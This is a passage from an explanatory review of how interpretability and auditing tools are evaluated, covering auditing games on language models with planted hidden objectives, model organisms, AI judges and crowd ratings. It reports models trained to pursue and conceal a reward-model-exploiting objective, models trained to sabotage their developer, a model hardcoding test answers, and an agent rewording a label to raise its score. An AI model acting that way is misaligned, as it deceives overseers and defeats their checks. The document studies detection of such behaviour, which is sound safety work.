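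TopK's nearly perfect result when all features were equally common shows that recovery was possible despite the crowding. The failure of the other three designs is therefore strong evidence against them as the researchers trained them. There is no proof that full recovery was possible in the version with rare features, where some of the missing 91% to 93% may have appeared too seldom for any method to learn.

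## Planted behaviours in language models

Researchers can also plant something in a full-sized language model, such as an odd habit, a secret word or a goal that the model learns to conceal. They know what they planted, but not how the model represents or produces it. In an auditing game, one team trains the model and another investigates it without knowing what to look for. An explanation tool counts as useful if investigators succeed more often with it than without it.

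### A hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Its target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that did whatever it expected to score highly with a reward model, the model that grades answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how it got this objective. It was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

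Three of the four teams of people who investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Their tools included sparse autoencoders, whose active features helped identify the objective. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this early work depended on access to the training data. Anthropic explains that the interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the documents that caused it. A feature label can therefore be useful even if it describes the feature badly, as long as it leads an auditor to the right document.

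People can't play the same game twice, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and its main weakness was sticking with its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These rates may be too high, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agents.

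The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target model's own training data, but failed with one trained on data that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder was mostly a complicated way of searching those documents.

### Descriptions of internal states as a tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this route by training both a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to do more than list the target's habits. Its report had to establish that the target knew these habits exploited documented errors of reward models.

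Without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without that tool won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

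The descriptions also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. They made no difference when agents could search only the first-stage data, because a search for "reward model" returned the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents did better with this smaller collection than with all the data. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later training stages, where they expected to find the fault.

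It is less clear whether the winning descriptions were true of the activations. The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, began as a copy of the target and so had indirectly learned about the Oxford paper. When it received an activation about chocolate, it could have added the reward model from what it had learned in training. However, verbalizers trained on a later layer presumably had the same knowledge, and they often mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. This suggests that the descriptions depend on what the activation contains.

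That result also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that help.

The grading may have favoured the descriptions too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause that accepts it. The change is reasonable, but it lets an agent win by quoting a description, with no independent check that the description is right.

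### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on a single target gives little evidence of how it would do on others. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, or praise given only to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that displayed it and with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which (KTO) also penalized examples of confessions.

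The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model found the planted behaviour among them. Each condition ran 16 times per target.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the target continues raw text), with a helper model | 58.0% |
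| User sampling (the target writes the user's message), with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the investigator writes the start of the target's reply), with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool, which evidently mattered more than the choice of tool. None of the three best tools examines the target model's internals. Text completion did especially well on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because these models readily produce text like their training documents.

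Tools that read or change activations helped in one of the four training conditions. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer activation as if it were the final one and lists the words it makes most likely, gave little benefit in any condition.

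Despite these averages, some tools clearly helped in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance led it to ask the right questions. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, and two of the tools that use a helper model raised it to 15.

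### Usefulness and truth

An accurate explanation can fail to help an investigator. One model cheated at programming by hardcoding the answers to tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features were closely related to the behaviour, but the investigators went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool supplies good evidence but the investigator doesn't turn it into the right hypothesis.

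A false explanation can help just as easily, because investigators check their ideas by questioning the target. If a description wrongly claimed that the target was writing a speech against AI laws, an agent might ask about AI laws and find the planted scepticism. The tool would get credit for the discovery even though its claim was false. False leads can also hinder an investigation. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they did not have, and investigators wasted time on these reports.

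An investigator can identify some planted behaviours by guessing. If it submitted the same ten guesses for every model, all of them familiar worries about AI, and they happened to cover 3 of the 14 behaviours, it would score 21% without querying any of the models. The average on the hardest group of models was 22.2%. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than the rates themselves, since investigators without the tool can make the same guesses.

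Investigators usually also know that there is something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models as a control. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the benign ones. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide.

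A tool may also get credit for something that a direct question would have revealed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite irrelevant facts. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The most that a tool can add to its accuracy is

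gain ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's own explanation and W is the tool's output. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y beyond D, V and X. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the model's own explanation reveals the whole rule, the tool can add nothing.

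When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based methods, which measure how strongly each fact affects the answer, added 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, because their output mostly reflected the facts in the prompt and their values rather than which facts decided the answer.

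### How the behaviour got into the model

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on data almost entirely about that behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that this leaves conspicuous traces. Even on unrelated text, the average difference between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning is often enough to reveal the behaviour. A tool may therefore do well in an auditing game by detecting traces that a naturally acquired behaviour would not leave.

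In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily tools find a planted behaviour. (A model with a planted behaviour is usually called a "model organism".) They planted three harmless behaviours in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the behaviour should then come mainly from the training method.

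The way a behaviour was planted greatly affected how hard the model was to read. In the most realistic method, the researchers mixed the behaviour into the model's original training data instead of adding a separate stage at the end. The resulting models were almost always among the two hardest to read with activation oracles or steering. Models that learned the behaviour only by imitating another model's answers were also hard to read. Activation oracles led to the right answer 16.3% of the time for these imitators, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves a trace of its unnatural data, whereas an imitator is trained only on ordinary-looking answers.

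The ranking of the methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model, so no simple correction follows. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, but doing so lowered the activation oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. In AuditBench, models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on conversations, but this may not hold elsewhere either. The strongest results also generally required a copy of the model from before the behaviour was planted, which an auditor of a new commercial model may not have.

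Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two of the cake-baking models that each showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and the logit lens found words about the behaviour less often in that model than in the other. Across 19 models covering three planted behaviours, the logit lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. With so few models and behaviours, some of this correlation may reflect differences between the behaviours.

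The models from *Pando* had suffered similar damage. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. Its poor showing there may therefore be partly due to the models. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original,

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

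and choosing q between 0 and 1 so that the behaviour stays strong while the model otherwise remains close to normal.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Tools that had helped in auditing games gave no benefit when Karvonen and colleagues tested them on naturally occurring behaviour with CHIVE. They argue that the tools helped in the games because a planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place. If a model has a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for a concept that is active just as the model begins its reply but appears nowhere in the prompt. But when Gemma misread a function because of the names "max" and "min", those names were in the prompt, so a description that mentioned them would not have looked unusual.

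This difference seems to depend more on where a behaviour's cause lies than on whether someone planted it. Faulty training data unintentionally made Opus 4.6 answer in Russian, and the clue was a theme that the prompt could not explain. Auditing games are probably a fairer test for faults of this kind than for ordinary reactions to a prompt, but they may make such faults look easier to find than they are. Szablewski and colleagues changed only one late stage of training, and they expect behaviours learned earlier to leave fainter traces.

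## Agreement with human experts and with AI judges

Ordinary models contain no planted answer, but researchers have published accounts of what each part does in a few circuits, and these can serve as answer keys. An agent explains the same circuit, and another model, the judge, decides whether the agent's explanation matches the published one. Haklay and colleagues built such a test in March 2026 and then examined how meaningful a match was.

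### Six published circuits

Two of the circuits choose between "Mary" and "John", one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four complete a year that must come after another year, form acronyms, recall an object's colour, and keep track of which box contains what. The six circuits have between 8 and 64 components, which the original researchers sorted into two to seven groups by role.

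The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one component at a time. It could see where a head attends, apply the logit lens, and replace the component's output with the output that component produced on another prompt. In each round, it wrote several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components based on the finished descriptions.

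GPT-5 acted as the judge and matched each description to one of the published ones. Haklay and colleagues computed three scores:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose descriptions GPT-5 matched to the right published role.
- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same check to the agent's groups. It is the share of components in each group that have the role GPT-5 chose for the group, averaged over the groups.
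- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published groups so that as many components as possible coincide, and reports the share that do.

Suppose the experts paired head A with B and C with D, but the agent puts A, B and C in one group and D in another. If GPT-5 matches the agent's first group to the role of A and B, and its second to that of D, cluster functionality accuracy is (2/3 + 1) / 2, or 83%. Component assignment accuracy is 3/4, or 75%.

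The agent scored fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and had it write each description in a single pass, without being able to test its ideas. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or the scores could not measure what they added.

### What a match can hide

The answer key can be wrong, as with the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M. An agent that correctly reported this head's irregular behaviour could lose points. Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in the circuit that tracks boxes. Its discoverers had described 40 heads as fetching the correct object, but 28 of them attended most to that object on fewer than half of 500 prompts, and one did so on only 2%. The prompts list several objects, so even 30% may be well above chance, but the description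 clearly doesn't fit all 40 heads equally well.

The explainer may also know the published answer beforehand. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the "Mary" and "John" circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their published roles, without running any experiments. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader would probably not have noticed that it knew the circuit. Claude did not recognize the box-tracking circuit but guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

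To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed noise into its experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Scores dropped substantially only when the noise level α was above 0.7. Claude evidently needed the experiments to some extent, since memory alone would have kept the scores high. The steady scores at lower noise levels are harder to interpret. If a head gives 85% of its attention to the right name and α is 0.6, the mixture has 34% on that name and 51% on a random token. Claude could have relied on memory in such cases, or it could still have found the pattern by comparing prompts, if the noise fell on a different token each time.

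A match with the published answer doesn't show whether the experiments supported the conclusion. In one run, the agent tested a head on sentences with other verbs and with companies in place of people, and concluded that the head was specialized for human names. These experiments didn't count toward the score, and an agent that reached the published answer through a faulty experiment would have scored the same.

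*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents a system that grades the code and experiments behind a finding as well as the written account. The system evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents. Its evaluations agreed with those of human experts and identified 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

### Models as judges

With planted circuits, the correct answers are known and agents are less likely to have memorized them. Khan and colleagues tested agents on 84 small networks from *InterpBench*, leaving out the two with the "Mary" and "John" task because the agents might remember it. People had written the correct role of each of the 163 components, based on the program its network implements.

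Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded every explanation as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counted. This reduces but doesn't remove the effect of a judge grading its own writing too highly. If Gemini does this, the final grade for its explanations depends only on GPT-5.4, whereas both judges grade Claude's explanations strictly.

Khan and colleagues also had two people grade 68 descriptions without knowing which model had written them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

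κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often two graders agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of items and chance would give 60%, κ is 0.75. The two people reached 0.83 with each other, and the combined grades of the AI judges reached 0.76 with the combined grades of the people. For descriptions of a whole circuit's task, the figures were 0.96 and 0.80.

AI judges also seem adequate for the simpler task of deciding whether a passage fits a label. *RouterInterp* (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialized blocks. Two people and a language model judged whether 150 passages fit descriptions of those blocks. The AI judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other.

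These results show that a model can compare two texts much as a person would. They support the truth of an explanation only when the text it is compared with is true, as it was for the planted circuits. On those circuits, the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right role from five broad categories for 79% of components, but no agent's written descriptions averaged more than 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges' grades also didn't reflect differences in how the agents worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran without errors 93% of the time and GPT-5.4's only 52%, yet GPT-5.4 still chose the right category for 74% of components. The agents could retry failed code, which may explain the small gap in results.

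### Exchanging heads with the same role

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs neither experts nor a judge. If two attention heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers exchanged each set separately between every pair of heads, on 40 prompts per task, and defined the distance between two heads as

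d = ½ · (√JSD_where + √JSD_what)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the exchange, and is 0 if nothing changes. Each head then gets a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. The table gives the average over all heads. It leaves out the task with years, whose heads all belong to one group.

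| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run | Single pass, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" and "John", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| "Mary" and "John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

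The experts' groupings scored well above random ones on every task, so the test detects real similarities between heads. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher tended to agree more with those of the experts (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74). For the fifth, in Pythia-160M, the correlation was only 0.03. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of several runs, which makes sense because the runs vary so much.

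The formula doesn't include the descriptions, however, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly would get the same score even if it consistently called the heads that copy the right name "punctuation detectors". The test can show that heads given the same description do different things, but not that the description is correct. That would take a causal test of what the description predicts, like those for whole circuits.

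Exchangeability is also an imperfect sign of a shared role. Two heads that barely affect the task will appear to share a role because exchanging them changes little. Two heads in distant layers could do the same job but read their input in different forms, so exchanging them would disrupt both. The experts' score of 0.02 for object colours could therefore mean that their groups were poor or that the test failed to detect what the heads had in common. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

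### Ratings from a crowd

Labels for single units are simple enough for non-experts to check, so researchers often pay online workers to rate them. The workers usually see only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, so they would approve the label "the word stop" for the "stop" feature.

*Beyond Top Activations* has workers mark which images contain the concept a label names, then correlates their answers with a neuron's activation across the whole collection. Checking all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per label, and a small random sample usually misses rare concepts. If 50 of the images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them.

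The researchers therefore choose informative images more often:

q(x) = 0.8 · q_model(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

p gives every image the same chance of being chosen. q_model gives a higher chance to images that are likely to contribute most to the correlation, based on the neuron's activation and a prediction of whether the concept is present. The prediction comes from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. An image that is 20 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts 1/20 as much, so choosing it more often doesn't bias the estimate. This method needed about a thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy.

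The workers also made mistakes on about 23% of images. With a rare concept, that is enough to swamp the correct answers. If one worker checked all 50,000 images, there would be about 38 correct reports of the concept and 11,500 false ones. Several ratings per image help, but a majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. The researchers calculate the probability that it is present:

P = β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

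where k of m workers said yes, η is the error rate, and β is the probability before anyone has looked. With η = 0.23 and β = 0.05, two yeses out of three give a probability of only 15%, and three give 66%. A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases. Pooling the ratings this way reduced the number needed to about a third, and together the two methods lowered the cost of the study from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

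The best labelling method, Linear Explanations, reached a correlation of only about 0.2. It fits a neuron's whole range of activation, and it beat newer methods in which language models write the labels. The researchers think the newer methods focus too much on strong activations and produce labels of uneven quality.

Linear Explanations, the winning method, may have benefited from using SigLIP to create its labels, because the study also used SigLIP to help choose images and, in the main analysis, to set the starting probability β for each image. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier, smaller version of the study that tried both SigLIP's β and a β that was the same for every image. On one of the two networks, Linear Explanations led the next method by 0.05 with SigLIP's β and by 0.03 with the uniform one. It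 came first either way, but part of its lead evidently came from SigLIP.

### Experts who scored below the machines

Researchers can also score human-written labels with the same tests they use for machine-written ones. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B. The first came from delphi, EleutherAI's standard software, and the second from an agent that could invent test sentences, steer the model and revise its label. Interpretability researchers wrote the third after testing prompts and steering the model on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine labels and did the scoring.

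| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best label for only one feature. The post's summary compares their detection score of 58% with the other methods' overall averages, which exaggerates how far behind the experts were.

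Several of the low scores seem to result from problems with the test. For a feature that delphi labelled "The phrase 'so far'", an expert wrote that it was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Delphi's label scored 97.5% on detection and the expert's 59%. Yet every passage that fits delphi's label also fits the expert's, and random passages where the feature is inactive will rarely contain "thus far" or "to date". The most likely explanation is that Haiku misapplied the longer label. The experts nearly matched delphi on the embedding test, which compares texts numerically instead of having a model apply the label, and this supports that explanation.

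In another case, the expert described a feature by its effect on the output, saying that it predicts a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for delphi's description of the input. Detection doesn't test claims about effects on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind.

The machine labels also had an advantage because the agent could see its scores while it worked. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times for a gain of 2% without investigating further. The agent rarely used steering, which didn't raise its scores. A simple script beat both delphi and the agent by trying several ways of writing a label and keeping the highest-scoring one.

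None of this proves that the experts' labels were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne call them better by criteria they set themselves, which the experts had written their labels to meet. One expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. The researchers report that it held up in manual testing but give no figures. A label that leads a reader to the wrong answer this often is either mistaken or too hard to apply, and both are faults in a label that other people are supposed to use.

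Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that all three methods may be close to the best possible scores, because many features have no clean description. The best scores did fall from 91.6% for features concentrated on a single token to 76.7% for the most diffuse ones. But the script outscored delphi and the agent, so those two could still have improved. A fairer comparison would have people apply both sets of labels to the same passages, including near misses, and would use steering to test claims about a feature's effect.
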